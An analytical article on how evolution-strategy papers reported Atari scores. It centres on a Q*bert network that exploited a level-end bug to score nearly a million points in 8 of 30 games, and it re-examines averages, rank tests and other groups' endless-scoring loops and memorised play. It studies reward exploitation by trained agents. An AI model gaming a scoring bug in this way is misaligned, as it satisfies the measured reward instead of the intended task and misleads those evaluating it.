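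Nobody has published a step-by-step comparison of a successful rollout and a failed one, so we don't know where the agent went wrong in the 22 games. It may have missed the pause in some and gone off course before finishing the pyramid in others. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found similar inconsistency in Breakout, where their best network dug a tunnel through the bricks and scored heavily from some starts but quickly lost from others.

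### How training can lock onto a lucky game

A single game decides each offspring's rank. If an offspring that triggers the bug from one start in ten happens to get that start, it looks as good as an offspring that triggers the bug every time.

Training also involves so many games that even a rare accident can happen several times. If random variation triggered the bug in only one game out of 100,000, a training run of 800,000 games would still include about eight such games. The offspring playing each of those games would almost certainly rank first.

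What happens next depends on how much weight the algorithm gives to first place. In canonical ES with µ = 50, the best offspring's 8.2% comes from

$$w_1 = \frac{\log 50.5-\log 1}{\sum_{k=1}^{50}\left(\log 50.5-\log k\right)} = \frac{3.922}{47.62} \approx 8.2\%$$

In OpenAI ES with λ = 798, the ranks go from 0 to 797/798 in equal steps and add up to 398.5. The best offspring's share of that total is

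$$\frac{797/798}{398.5} = \frac{2}{798} \approx 0.25\%$$

One lucky game therefore moves the canonical ES network 8.2% of the way along the winner's noise, and the other 49 parents supply the rest of the step. This may not be enough to carry the exploit over to the new network, in which case the discovery fades. But if it makes the bug even slightly more likely among the next offspring, several of them may trigger it at once and take the top places together. Their combined share then grows quickly:

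| Offspring that trigger the bug | Share in canonical ES | Share in OpenAI ES |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 798 | 8.2% | 0.25% |
| 10 of 798 | 51% | 2.5% |
| 50 of 798 | 100% | 12% |

Once 50 of the 798 offspring (about 6%) trigger the bug, every parent in canonical ES is one that triggered it. In OpenAI ES, the other 748 offspring would still have 88% of the rank weight.

These shares are calculated from the two published update rules and leave out the mirrored noise and the optimiser in OpenAI ES. An algorithm that gives the best offspring a small share can still move towards it if many offspring are perturbed in a similar direction.

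No experiment has tested whether the difference in weights explains why canonical ES found the bug and the rebuilt OpenAI ES did not. Canonical ES found it in one of three runs and OpenAI ES in none of three, so the difference may be due to chance. The closest thing to a test is the 18 training runs with different values of µ, because µ changes the winner's share of the weight. By the same formula, that share is 28% at µ = 10 and 1.5% at µ = 400. If heavy weighting helps training settle on the bug, runs with small µ should find it more often. Three runs per value are far too few to show this, even with every score available.

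## What does the reported score of 263,242 mean?

The figure of 263,242 is the average of one network's 30 test games, and the network almost certainly never scored anything close to it. The level-end bug took it to nearly a million points in 8 games, and in the other 22 it probably scored a few thousand. These are the "5 hours" entries for Q\*bert in the results table of Chrabaszcz and colleagues, with the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the 30 scores spread, after the ± sign:

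| Rank of training run | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES (our) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 263,242 ± 433,050 | 12,775 ± 0 |
| Second | 16,673.3 ± 6.2 | 5,075 ± 0 |
| Third | 5,136.7 ± 4,093.9 | 4,300 ± 0 |

Subtracting 433,050 from 263,242 gives about −170,000, and a Q\*bert score cannot be negative, so the first entry does not mean "263,242, give or take 433,050".

### Reconstructing the games

The group did not publish the 30 individual scores, but we can estimate them from the average, the standard deviation and the count of 8 successes. Suppose that every game with the bug scored $H$ and every other game scored $L$. With $p = 8/30$:

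$$pH + (1-p)L = 263{,}242, \qquad (H-L)\sqrt{p(1-p)} = 433{,}050$$

The square root is about 0.442, so the second equation puts $H$ about 979,000 points above $L$. The first equation then gives $L \approx 2{,}100$ and $H \approx 981{,}000$. Another common formula for the standard deviation divides by 29 instead of 30, and the paper does not specify which one the group used. That formula gives $L \approx 6{,}500$ and $H \approx 969{,}000$.

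So the agent scored roughly 970,000 to 981,000 points in a game where it triggered the bug, and roughly 2,000 to 6,500 in a game where it didn't. The higher range matches the preprint, in which Chrabaszcz and colleagues reported a score close to a million.

The real scores must have varied within each group, but this has little effect on the estimate. If the eight big scores had a standard deviation of 50,000, the estimate for the low games would rise by only about 500 points. The 30 games add up to about 7.9 million points, so regardless of the standard deviation, the eight big scores cannot have averaged more than about 987,000, even if the other 22 games scored nothing.

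The low games look poor compared with the network's earlier performance. The three canonical ES networks, one of which later found the bug after more training, had already reached 5,850 to 8,000 points at the "1 hour" mark. The extra training therefore gained that network very little in 22 of its 30 games and may well have made it worse.

Clearing the first pyramid is worth 3,625 points, including the bonus. At most 12 of the 22 low-scoring games can have got that far if those games averaged 2,100 points, but all 22 might have if they averaged 6,500. It isn't possible to tell from the published numbers whether the network usually failed before clearing the first pyramid or just after it.

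The average is the score per game we would expect if this network played a great many games and kept the same success rate, but 30 games are too few to measure it well. Each additional success raises the average by about 32,000 points, nearly twice the next-best network's average. The exact interval for the success rate, 12% to 46%, corresponds to an average between about 120,000 and 450,000.

### The time limit and the score counter

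In the games with the bug, the network played for nearly 28 minutes, until it reached the 25,000-step limit, and scored about 39 points per step, or 35,000 per minute. A game with the bug earned as many points as the bonuses for clearing more than 300 pyramids.

A different limit would have produced a different average from the same network. The estimates below assume a constant rate of 39 points per step, 8 successes in 30 games, and low games that end well before any of these limits:

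| Limit in steps | Playing time | Score with the bug | Average of 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,500 | 5 minutes | 175,000 | 50,000 |
| 12,500 | 14 minutes | 490,000 | 133,000 |
| 25,000 | 28 minutes | 975,000 | 263,000 |

With a five-minute limit, the network would still come first in the table, but its score would be three times the next network's instead of about 16 times. The longer limit the researchers used accounts for most of the 263,242 points. They chose it before they knew about the bug, for reasons unrelated to Q\*bert.

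Doubling the limit might not double the score, because the score counter may run out of digits. The rewards from one game add up to the counter's final reading minus its first. If the counter passed its maximum and went back to zero, the software would register a loss of nearly a million points, unless it corrected for this.

The programming package *ale-sys 0.1.2*, on Docs.rs, includes a copy of the emulator's source code, which has a general routine for reading three-byte scores. Each byte holds two decimal digits, so the highest possible reading is 999,999. This gives reason to suspect a rollover at one million, but the routine serves many games and doesn't establish how Q\*bert stores its score or whether the software makes a correction for that game.

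According to Atari Compendium's entry on the bait loop, the counter rolls over much earlier, at 100,000. That cannot have limited the Freiburg scores, because differences between readings of a five-digit counter could not add up to an average of 263,242. Either the software read more digits or it corrected for the rollover.

A ceiling of 999,999 probably did not stop the eight big games either. If they had all finished there, they would have averaged more than the 987,000 that the total allows. The time limit, which is the preprint's explanation, is more likely. At 39 points per step, a limit only about 650 steps longer would have taken the network to a million, and without a correction its best games might have been recorded with some of its lowest scores.

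### What remains without the extreme score

Canonical ES averaged 95,017 across its three training runs and OpenAI ES averaged 7,383 across its three, a ratio of nearly 13 to 1. About nine-tenths of the points canonical ES scored in its 90 test games came from the eight games where the bug occurred.

The median, the middle of the three scores, is much less sensitive to one extreme value. It is 16,673 for canonical ES and 5,075 for OpenAI ES, so canonical ES is still ahead by a factor of about 3.3.

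Taking the median only partly removes the bug's influence, because the exploiting network still ranks first and makes 16,673 the middle score. Most of canonical ES's advantage over OpenAI ES disappears if we score the exploiting network by the average of its low games alone. That average is between 2,100 and 6,500, and the other two networks scored 16,673 and 5,137. The canonical ES average would then be 8,000 to 9,400, against 7,383 for OpenAI ES, and its median would be 5,137 to 6,500, against 5,075.

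That is probably too harsh on canonical ES. Part of the 10 hours of training went into adapting this network to the bug, and without the bug the network might have learned to play properly and scored higher. Nobody knows what it would have scored, so the fair comparison lies somewhere between the two calculations.

The second canonical ES network may also have benefited from a bug. Chrabaszcz and colleagues did not identify the training run that produced the bait loop. The network's usual score of 16,675 points could come from about 33 Coilys at 500 points each, but it could equally come from ordinary play, since four pyramids at 3,625 points each would give 14,500. The bait loop may also have come from one of the 15 networks outside the main table. If it came from the second network, the median of 16,673 depends on an exploit as well.

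### A significant win that may be a loss

Q\*bert contributes three of the 24 pairings behind the group's claim that canonical ES is competitive. In the results table, bold type marks the higher average in each pairing and blue marks a significant difference. Counting the results in the preprint's "5 hours" columns gives the reported tally of 9 significant wins for canonical ES, 7 losses and 8 ties. The pairing of 263,242 with 12,775 is one of the 9 wins.

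The Mann–Whitney test compares every score from one network with every score from the other and counts how often each network's is higher, rather than comparing their averages. Two sets of 30 scores make 900 comparisons. If neither network tended to score higher, each would have the higher score in about 450.

In this pairing the count is unusually simple, because the OpenAI ES network scored exactly 12,775 every time. All that matters is how many of the canonical ES network's games were above that score. The eight games with the bug certainly were, and they win 8 × 30 = 240 comparisons. If all 22 low games were below it, OpenAI ES wins the other 660. Allowing for ties, the standard deviation of the count is about 63, so

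$$z = \frac{240 - 450}{63} \approx -3.3$$

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.001. The difference is significant, as the blue type indicates, but the network with the higher ranks belongs to OpenAI ES. Counting this pairing as a loss changes the tally to 8 wins, 8 losses and 8 ties.

This is arithmetic based on the reconstruction, and some of the 22 low games may have beaten 12,775. The outcome of the test at the 5% level depends on how many did:

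| Low games above 12,775 | Games above 12,775 in total | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 | OpenAI ES significantly ahead |
| 3 to 11 | 11 to 19 | No significant difference |
| 12 to 22 | 20 to 30 | Canonical ES significantly ahead |

Canonical ES's win is justified on ranks only if at least 12 of the 22 games described as low in the preprint scored 12,800 or more, since scores go up in steps of 25. Those 12 games alone would total 153,600 points, but the reconstruction leaves between 46,000 and 143,000 for all 22. A wide enough spread among the big scores would leave enough points for those 12, but the other ten low games would then have to score almost nothing. The pairing is much more likely to be a loss, or a tie that would make the tally 8 to 7 with 9 ties.

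The most likely explanation for the win is that Chrabaszcz and colleagues used the test to decide whether two networks differed and the averages to decide which was better. The network with the higher average usually ranks higher too, but it may not if a few huge scores pull its average far above its score in a typical game. They did not say whether they also checked which network ranked higher.

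The pairing can reasonably be called a win for the canonical ES network, because average score is the usual measure on these games and its average is far higher. A t-test, which compares averages, would favour it with a p-value of about 0.004. Yet if the two networks played one game each, the OpenAI ES network would probably win about 73% of the time. Both results are correct, but they answer different questions, and a rank test addresses which network is more likely to win a single game.

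The same difficulty could affect the paper's count of 16 cases out of 24 in which canonical ES improved significantly between "1 hour" and "5 hours". If Q\*bert's top row is one of the 16, then the 5-hour score of 263,242 ± 433,050 was counted as an improvement over a 1-hour network that scored 8,000 every time. In the reconstruction, most of the 5-hour network's games scored below 8,000, so a rank test would indicate a decline.

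### Does Breakout have the same problem?

Two of the other canonical ES wins also have standard deviations larger than their averages. These are the "5 hours" results for Breakout:

| Rank of training run | Canonical ES | OpenAI ES (our) | Significant advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 105.7 ± 158 | 26.1 ± 5.8 | Canonical ES |
| Second | 80 ± 143.4 | 19.4 ± 6.6 | Canonical ES |
| Third | 12.7 ± 17.7 | 14.2 ± 2.7 | OpenAI ES |

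As in Q\*bert, the Breakout averages of the top two canonical ES networks describe a typical game poorly. Nobody published a count of good and bad games for Breakout, so this reconstruction assumes that an ordinary game scored 20. On that assumption, the best network had about seven games near 400 and 23 ordinary ones, and the second-best had four or five games above 400. Real scores surely didn't split this neatly, but a few large ones must account for much of both averages.

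Whether the rank test should give the best network a win or a loss depends on its scores in ordinary games. If it usually scored about 20, most of its games fell below those of a rival that averaged 26 with little variation, and the win should be a loss. The win is correct if it usually scored about 35. The averages and standard deviations are consistent with either figure. From some starts the best network lost quickly with only a few points, which suggests the lower figure but doesn't prove it.

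In the "1 hour" results, the second-ranked canonical ES network scored 13 ± 17.1 against 11.8 ± 3.3, which the table marks as a significant win. The third scored 10.7 ± 15.1 against 11.4 ± 3.6, which the table marks as a significant loss. In both comparisons, the canonical ES scores varied much more and the averages were about a point apart. The typical canonical ES game was probably worse in both cases, and the table probably marked the network with the higher average as the winner. This isn't certain, because one game of about 100 points among otherwise decent ones could also produce 13 ± 17.1.

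If both "5 hours" wins in Breakout and the Q\*bert win were really losses, the tally would be 6 wins, 10 losses and 8 ties. Anyone with the 30 scores behind each entry could settle this in minutes.

The high scores in Breakout deserve more credit than those in Q*bert, because no programming error inflated them. Tunnelling through the bricks is a legitimate strategy, but the network could not use it reliably, so its average score overstates how well it usually played.

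### Thirty games are not thirty trials

Even a correctly applied rank test on rollouts compares only two particular networks. On Q\*bert, the best two OpenAI ES networks scored 12,775 and 5,075 in each of their 30 games. The first wins all 900 pairwise comparisons, which gives a p-value below one in a trillion. But both networks were trained with the same algorithm, so this result can't be evidence that one algorithm is better than another. For comparing algorithms, the 60 games provide only two observations, one for each training run.

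We can instead apply the same test to the training runs, using each run's average score. With three runs per algorithm there are nine comparisons, and canonical ES scores higher in eight of them in Q\*bert. The two-sided p-value is 0.2. No result could have been significant, because two groups of three scores can be ordered in only 20 ways, and the p-value would have been 0.1 even if canonical ES had scored higher in all nine comparisons.

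The size of the outlier does not affect this calculation. An average of 16,700 instead of 263,242 would give the same eight wins.

### Pairing the best with the best

The two networks in each pair are linked only by their rank in average score. The top canonical ES network could equally have been paired with the one that scored 4,300, and its low-scoring games might have been comparable to that network's games. Even the direction of the rank test therefore depends partly on how sorting paired the networks.

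Sorting also makes it more likely that one algorithm will come out ahead in every pair. Suppose we train three networks with each of two equally good algorithms. One algorithm has the higher average in all three pairs 25% of the time if we pair the networks at random, and 50% of the time if we sort each algorithm's networks and pair them by rank. (Of the 20 possible orders of the six networks, five put the first algorithm ahead in every sorted pair, and five put the second ahead.) This happens because a strong network in first place moves its algorithm's other networks down a rank, so they are compared with weaker networks.

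The three rows for a game are therefore not three separate pieces of evidence, and the tally of 24 pairings looks like more data than it is. Comparing every training run with every rival on the same game avoids the arbitrary pairing. By average score, the 72 comparisons at "5 hours" come out like this:

| Game | Canonical ES ahead | OpenAI ES ahead | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 8 | 1 | 0 |
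| Beam Rider | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| Breakout | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Enduro | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Pong | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Q\*bert | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 2 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 3 |

These comparisons are not independent either, since each network appears in three of them, and six networks per game are too few to rank the algorithms on any one game. But the total is close to even, which fits the group's claim that canonical ES was competitive. That claim does not depend on the bug, because canonical ES still leads in 33 to 35 of the 72 comparisons if the exploiting network's score is only the average of its low-scoring games.

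## Did other neuroevolution papers have extreme runs, and how did they report them?

Other neuroevolution papers also contain extreme results. Four years before the Freiburg paper, researchers at the University of Texas at Austin found evolved networks that could keep scoring forever in three Atari games. Later papers have scores far above or below the rest. But each group published a different statistic, and with some of these, a training run like the Freiburg one on Q\*bert would not have shown up in the results table.

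### Endless scoring in three games

Hausknecht, Lehman and colleagues (2014), in *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, tried four methods on 61 games. The simplest, conventional neuroevolution, mixes and mutates the weights of a network whose wiring is fixed. CMA-ES is an evolution strategy that also learns which directions of noise tend to improve the score. NEAT evolves the network's wiring as well as its weights, and HyperNEAT evolves a small network that sets the weights of a much larger one.

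Each training run lasted 150 generations of 100 networks. Every network played one game, for a total of 15,000, and the published score is what the best network of the last generation got in its game. There were no separate rollouts, which would have added nothing because the emulator did not yet offer random starts, so the same network would have played exactly the same game again.

The group found endless scoring loops in Gopher, Elevator Action and Krull. The scores stayed finite only because every game stopped after 50,000 frames (nearly 14 minutes of play), about half the Freiburg limit. The group treated the loops as successes of neuroevolution, described them in the text and left the capped scores in the results table.

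The accompanying video page, the University of Texas at Austin's *A Neuroevolution Approach to General Atari Game Playing*, gives more detail, and the three loops turn out to have little in common:

- In Gopher, the network protects its last carrot from the gopher with quick reflexes and hard blows of the shovel. This is what the game asks for, done faster and for longer than a person could manage.
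- In Krull, the player gets an extra life for surviving a stage called the Widow of the Web. The network loses that life while crossing a desert on the next part of the route, returns to the web and earns it again. The group considered this a flaw in the game's design, since most Atari games award extra lives at rising score thresholds.
- In Elevator Action, the network repeats a sequence of timed jumps and ducks. Bullets sometimes touch the player and the death animation starts, but the player doesn't die. The group wondered whether this was a bug.

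The Krull loop is an odd strategy that the scoring rules allow, which is what the Freiburg group first thought the bait loop in Q\*bert was. The Gopher result comes from skilled play. The Elevator Action result may depend on a programming error, but nobody on the Texas team seems to have checked.

None of these loops produced a score that stands out. In Gopher, HyperNEAT found the loop but averaged 6,252 points, while CMA-ES averaged 10,428 and a planning program that used the emulator to look ahead reached 20,560. Someone reading only the table would have had no reason to suspect that one of the networks could play forever. An endless loop leads to an extreme score only if it also yields points quickly, as the level-end bug did at about 35,000 points a minute.

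An exploit can still score poorly. In Beam Rider, an evolved ship learned to stay between the lanes, where nothing could hit it. But it had to leave that position to shoot, and the best average for any method was 1,900 points, against a human record of 23,020. In Kung Fu Master, a network stood still and hit whoever came near, and this beat the human record. The group attributed such behaviour to training that rewarded only the final score.

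### Best networks and average networks

The Texas paper is inconsistent about how many training runs each score is based on. According to the caption of its results table, each evolved score comes from a single training run, but an appendix lists five trials for nearly every method.

The decimals in the table show that most of the scores are averages of five training runs, so the caption is wrong. A game of Breakout always ends with a whole number of points, but HyperNEAT's entry for Breakout is 40.8. Every score for the methods with five trials is a multiple of 0.2, as an average of five whole numbers must be. The one evolved column with a single trial contains only whole numbers.

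The text, however, quotes higher scores, presumably from the best of the five networks. These are the three games in which Hausknecht and colleagues reported that conventional neuroevolution had beaten the best human score:

| Game | Score in the text | Average in the table | Human record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 252 | 223 | 237 |
| Kung Fu Master | 99,800 | 83,080 | 65,130 |
| Video Pinball | 407,876 | 335,109 | 56,851 |

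The choice of statistic matters in Bowling, where the best network beat the human record but the average one did not. HyperNEAT's average of 250 did beat the record, so the claim still holds for neuroevolution as a whole. In the other two games, the averages are also above the record. Longer training might also explain the gap, since the video page describes 250 generations and the paper gives 150.

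If the appendix is right about the number of trials, the group made 36 training runs on Q\*bert. The highest average in the table is 2,165 points across five networks, or 10,825 points in total. No run can therefore have scored more than 10,825 points, so none can have used the level-end bug for long.

This is weak evidence that the methods could not exploit the bug. Given the eight averages, at most 9 of the 36 networks could have earned the 3,625 points for clearing the first pyramid, so at least 27 never reached the point where the bug can occur.

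### High scores from networks that could not see the game

Hausknecht and colleagues also trained networks that received random noise instead of the screen image. The noise was the same in every game, so a network could learn to press a certain button at a certain moment, but it could not react to anything in the game.

According to the count in *Evolving simple programs for playing Atari games* (2018), networks with noise as input had the best score in 7 of the 61 games. Networks that received the raw pixels had the best score in only 5. (The strongest networks usually received a list of the objects on the screen, which the researchers had identified by hand.)

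This experiment gives us a way to check some of the extreme scores. If blind networks did as well as sighted ones, then the score is no evidence that the sighted networks were reacting to the game. The table shows the best average for each kind of input:

| Game | Objects as input | Noise as input | Random play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 10,428 | 2,600 | 213 |
| Krull | 25,909 | 10,005 | 1,780 |
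| Elevator Action | 32,820 | 31,120 | 4,027 |
| Bowling | 250 | 171 | 24 |
| Kung Fu Master | 87,340 | 57,820 | 553 |
| Video Pinball | 335,109 | 426,194 | 14,130 |

In Gopher the sighted networks scored four times as much as the blind ones, which fits the group's description of quick reflexes. Sight hardly helped in Elevator Action. The network in the video appears to dodge bullets, but a memorised routine could score nearly as well, and if the player sometimes survives a hit, the network may not need to dodge very well.

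In the strangest case, Video Pinball, the highest average came from networks that could not see the ball, and they scored more than seven times the human record. They had memorised a sequence of moves for a game that never varied, which is neither a bug nor skilled play in the usual sense. A no-op start would probably have ruined the sequence, because the moves would no longer have matched the position of the ball. The networks that could see the ball may have been doing something similar, so their record-breaking scores are hard to interpret too.

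Across all 61 games, both NEAT and HyperNEAT did significantly better with objects than with noise, so memorisation doesn't explain the Texas results in general. But it is a third possible explanation for an impressive score in a deterministic game, besides skill and a programming error.

### One training run per game

Salimans and colleagues used no-op starts, which made this kind of memorising harder. For each of 51 Atari games, they published only the average score over ten rollouts, with no measure of spread. Fuks and colleagues described the ten rollouts for each game as coming from a single training run.

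The Q\*bert score was 147.5, or about six cubes a game. That is lower than the 222.5 points Hausknecht and colleagues recorded for random play, though the starting conditions differed. A2C, a reinforcement-learning method that Salimans and colleagues tested with the same kind of rollouts, scored 15,759.

The original OpenAI ES score may also come from an extreme training run, but at the low end. The Freiburg group's three training runs of the rebuilt OpenAI ES averaged between 1,250 and 8,275 after the same training budget, and the worst of them scored more than eight times as much as the original. The original experiment may have differed in some way, but even if all four training runs had been made in exactly the same way, the original would have had a one in four chance of coming last. We can't tell from a single score whether OpenAI ES usually failed at Q\*bert or did unusually badly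 in that run.

Salimans and colleagues repeated some of their other experiments. They trained simulated robots from six random starts and averaged the learning curves, and they ran a test of training speed seven times and reported the median. Computing time probably explains why they trained only once on each Atari game. One run per game comes to nearly 37,000 processor-hours in total, and five per game would have taken more than 180,000.

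The most extreme high score in their table is 1,267,410 for Atlantis. As a raw number, it is far larger than the Freiburg average for Q\*bert, but it attracted much less attention. The reinforcement-learning methods A3C and A2C scored 772,392 and 2,872,645 in the same game, so the size of the score probably has more to do with Atlantis than with an unusual training run.

The Atlantis score of 1,267,410 is an average over ten games. The network might have scored about 1.27 million in every game, or about six million in each of two games and very little in the other eight. Salimans and colleagues did not describe how the network played, so the score could reflect good shooting, an exploit or a long time limit.

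The same format would have hidden what happened in Q\*bert. If the Freiburg group had published one training run and no spread, the entry could have been 263,242, 16,673 or 5,137. A reader who saw only 263,242 could not have known that most of the games went badly. With ten rollouts instead of 30, even the network that exploited the bug would have shown no sign of it about 4.5% of the time.

### A median of five training runs

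Such, Madhavan and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Neuroevolution*, chose a statistic that one extreme training run can hardly affect. The group, at Uber AI Labs, used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of separate networks instead of moving a single network towards its best offspring. One generation goes like this:

1. Make 1,000 offspring. Each is a copy of one of the previous generation's top 20 networks, chosen at random, with noise added to its weights.
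2. Let every offspring play one game and rank them by score.
3. Let the ten best play 30 more games each. Keep the one with the highest average, called the elite, unchanged in the next generation.

Step 3 is a precaution that canonical ES lacked. An offspring that did well in one lucky game has to do well again before it can become the elite. But the top 20 networks still become parents based on a single game, so the rest of the population can descend from networks that were only lucky.

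The precaution also protects less against huge scores than it appears to. Suppose a Q\*bert network triggered the level-end bug in one game out of 100 and otherwise scored 5,000. It would have a 26% chance of triggering the bug at least once in 30 games. One such game would raise its average to about 37,000, so it would be chosen as the elite over a network that reliably scored 16,675.

Such and colleagues trained five times on each of 13 games, which did not include Q\*bert. For each run, they picked the elite with the highest score and averaged its scores over 200 new rollouts. The published score is the median of the five averages.

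This protects the results table from outliers, but it also conceals them. Suppose a training method finds an exploit worth a million points in a third of its training runs, as canonical ES did in Q\*bert. The chance that at least one of five training runs finds it is

$$1-\left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^5 \approx 0.87$$

The median is a million or so only if at least three of the five find it. That has a probability of

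$$\binom{5}{3}\left(\tfrac13\right)^3\left(\tfrac23\right)^2+\binom{5}{4}\left(\tfrac13\right)^4\left(\tfrac23\right)+\left(\tfrac13\right)^5=\frac{51}{243}\approx 0.21$$

So about two times in three, the group would have had such a network, but the median would have looked ordinary.

An extreme run would have been visible in the charts in the paper's supplement, which include 95% bootstrapped confidence intervals for the median. Bootstrapping means drawing five scores from the original five many times, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the median varies. The highest score becomes the median whenever it is drawn at least three times, which happens in 5.8% of samples. The interval cuts off only the top 2.5%, so it extends up to the highest score and, by the same reasoning, down to the lowest. If the group calculated the intervals in the standard way, they show the full range of the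 five training runs, and a single million-point result would have stretched the bar across the chart.

The comparison with other methods is necessarily less careful. Such and colleagues compared their medians of five runs with the single scores that Salimans and colleagues had published for OpenAI ES. The genetic algorithm did better on 6 of the 13 games and worse on 7. Such and colleagues called all these comparisons preliminary because they had too few training runs to test the differences for each game.

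On Atlantis, the gap between the genetic algorithm and OpenAI ES may partly reflect different limits on game length. The genetic algorithm scored 76,273, about a seventeenth of the 1,267,410 for OpenAI ES. But Such and colleagues stopped training games after 20,000 frames, which is five and a half minutes if they counted the console's own frames. With six times as much training, their score rose to 129,167. If the test games had the same limit, a network scoring at that higher rate would have needed nearly an hour to match OpenAI ES.

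### A random network that could play Frostbite

The best-known extreme result in the Uber paper came from an untrained network. To check whether the genetic algorithm did anything useful, the group compared it with random search, which generates networks with random weights and keeps the best one. Both methods had a budget of a billion frames, enough for at least 50,000 games of at most 20,000 frames each.

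In Frostbite, the player jumps between rows of drifting ice to build an igloo and then enters it. One of the random networks scored 3,620. The reinforcement-learning system DQN averaged 797 after seven to ten days of training, and OpenAI ES scored 370.

A score like this could come from an exploit or from luck, and Such and colleagues looked into both possibilities. They reported that the network jumped down four rows of ice and back up three times while avoiding enemies. When the igloo was complete, it went straight in and collected the large reward. It then did the same on the next, harder level and picked up food for extra points. This is how a person would play the game, and nothing in the description suggests a bug.

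They also tested whether the network had only found a fixed sequence of moves that worked from one start. Over 200 rollouts with no-op starts, its median score was 3,170, or 88% of the original score. If only the number of idle actions varied, 200 rollouts would almost certainly have covered every possible start, but the test doesn't show how the network would perform from starts that vary in other ways.

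The median score was 3,170, with a 95% interval of 2,580 to 3,170, which suggests that many of the games ended with exactly 3,170 points. The network seems to have done the same thing from many of the starts, much as most of the Freiburg Q\*bert networks did. The Texas experiments give some evidence that Frostbite requires more than memory. Their best blind networks averaged 338 points, while the best networks with objects as input averaged 3,786.

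The Frostbite network got nearly its full score in a typical game, while the Q\*bert network that exploited the level-end bug got less than 1% of its full score. The Frostbite network played skillfully, even though it gained that skill by chance.

The network in the example was still an outlier for random search. The published Frostbite score for the method is 1,164, the median of five searches, and this network scored more than two and a half times that. Such and colleagues presented it as an example and did not include its score in the results table, which shows the method's typical results.

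The genetic algorithm's own Frostbite score, 4,536, is more reliable. It is the median of five training runs, so at least three of them averaged 4,536 or more, and a single lucky network can't account for it.

Skiing is harder to judge. The genetic algorithm scored −6,502 there, which the group believed was better than any earlier algorithm's score. Scores in Skiing are negative because the player loses points as time passes. Random search reached −7,679, and the genetic algorithm overtook DQN, A3C and OpenAI ES in its first generation, before any selection. Hausknecht and colleagues' blind networks also did better than all three, averaging between −8,836 and −9,612, compared with −15,443 for OpenAI ES.

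A player can evidently score well in Skiing without watching the slope. The Texas video page describes one network that missed some of the poles but was only 0.2 seconds slower than the human record. The record-breaking networks from the genetic algorithm may have skied well, or they may have gone downhill quickly and ignored the course. The published evidence doesn't show which, because Such and colleagues described how the networks played Frostbite but not how they played Skiing.

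### Training runs that get stuck

An unusually high score can also come from ordinary play, if most training runs get stuck and one does not. Chrabaszcz and colleagues found that most of their evolution-strategy networks learned the same poor strategy in Seaquest. The submarine dived to the bottom, shot left and right, and ran out of oxygen because the network had not learned to surface for air. This strategy is a local optimum, meaning that small changes to the network's weights don't improve it, and it easily beats random play. Their best Seaquest network may have escaped this local optimum, although they did not describe what it did differently.

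Such and colleagues measured how often training runs get stuck in a task they called the Image Hard Maze. A small robot gets more reward the closer it is to the goal in a straight line, regardless of walls. The direct route leads into dead ends, so a robot that always tries to get closer never reaches the goal. The group ran each evolutionary method ten times.

None of the methods that optimized for reward reached the goal. The genetic algorithm got stuck in the second of two traps. OpenAI ES got stuck near the first trap in 8 of its 10 training runs and reached the second in the other two. The group published this count, which is more informative than an average distance would have been, because the average would have fallen between the two traps, where the robot seldom ended up. With only ten runs, the 80% rate is fairly uncertain (95% exact interval about 44% to 97%).

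Such and colleagues thought the eight failures came from a narrow corridor near the first trap rather than from the trap itself. The robot had to pass through this corridor, and OpenAI ES could not learn to do so reliably. They suggested that this was because OpenAI ES improves the average result of its noisy copies, so it learns to avoid the corridor if one copy gets through but most of the others crash into the walls. A genetic algorithm can keep the one copy that got through.

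This would also make OpenAI ES tend to avoid an exploit that works only with very precise moves. Canonical ES might be somewhere in between, since it averages only its best offspring. That is a guess based on results from a maze task, and no one has tested it on the level-end bug.

The method that did solve the maze ignored the reward completely. Novelty search gives each network credit for behaving differently from the others. In the maze, a network's behaviour was the robot's position after 400 steps, written $b(\pi)$ for a network $\pi$. Its novelty was the average distance to the 25 most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past networks:

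$$\text{novelty}(\pi)=\frac{1}{25}\sum_{j=1}^{25}\text{dist}\big(b(\pi),\,b(\pi_j)\big)$$

The distance measure was the squared distance between final positions, and each network had a 1% chance of entering the archive. Once many robots had ended up in a trap, another robot that ended there received a low novelty score. The population spread through the maze and eventually reached the goal.

In *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Conti, Madhavan and colleagues at Uber (2017) added novelty search to evolution strategies. According to Fuks and colleagues, the results showed that the method can learn to play Atari games even when it ignores the reward. The Uber researchers also proposed training a group of diverse networks side by side and giving more computing time to the promising ones.

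Chrabaszcz and colleagues thought that last idea might raise their own scores and reduce the variation between training runs. It would do so partly by choosing among outliers. If one network in three gets out of a dead end, a method that trains three and keeps the best will usually look reliable, but each attempt is as likely to fail as before. Such a method should therefore count as one training run, however many networks it contains. It might also find more bugs, since exploiting an unfamiliar bug is as novel as using an unfamiliar strategy.

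### How the results compare

The published statistics could not have distinguished exploits from skilled play. Endless scoring in Gopher and Krull looks much the same in a table, and only videos showed that it depends on reflexes in Gopher and on a design flaw in Krull. In Frostbite, the description of the play did as much to rule out an exploit as the 200 rollouts did. It remains unclear whether the Atlantis and Skiing scores came from exploits or skill, because the researchers did not describe how the networks earned them.

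| Paper | Training runs per result | Test games per network | Published score | Extreme results and likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hausknecht and colleagues | 5 for most methods, 1 for one | None after training | Average across training runs | Krull loop: exploit of a design flaw. Gopher loop: skilled play. Elevator Action loop: unclear, possibly a bug. Video Pinball, 426,194: memorised moves |
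| Salimans and colleagues | 1 | 10 | Average, no spread | Atlantis, 1,267,410: unclear. Q\*bert, 147.5: unclear, possibly an unlucky training run |
| Such and colleagues, Atari | 5 | 200 | Median of five averages, with intervals in charts | Frostbite, 3,620: skilled play by a random network. Skiing, −6,502: unclear |
| Such and colleagues, maze | 10 | 1, because the maze never varies | Reward curves and a count of stuck training runs | OpenAI ES stuck near the first trap in 8 of 10: failure to learn a narrow passage |
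| Chrabaszcz and colleagues | 3 | 30 | Average and standard deviation for every training run | Q\*bert, 263,242: exploit of a bug |

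## Does the Q*bert result show that evolution strategies are strong?

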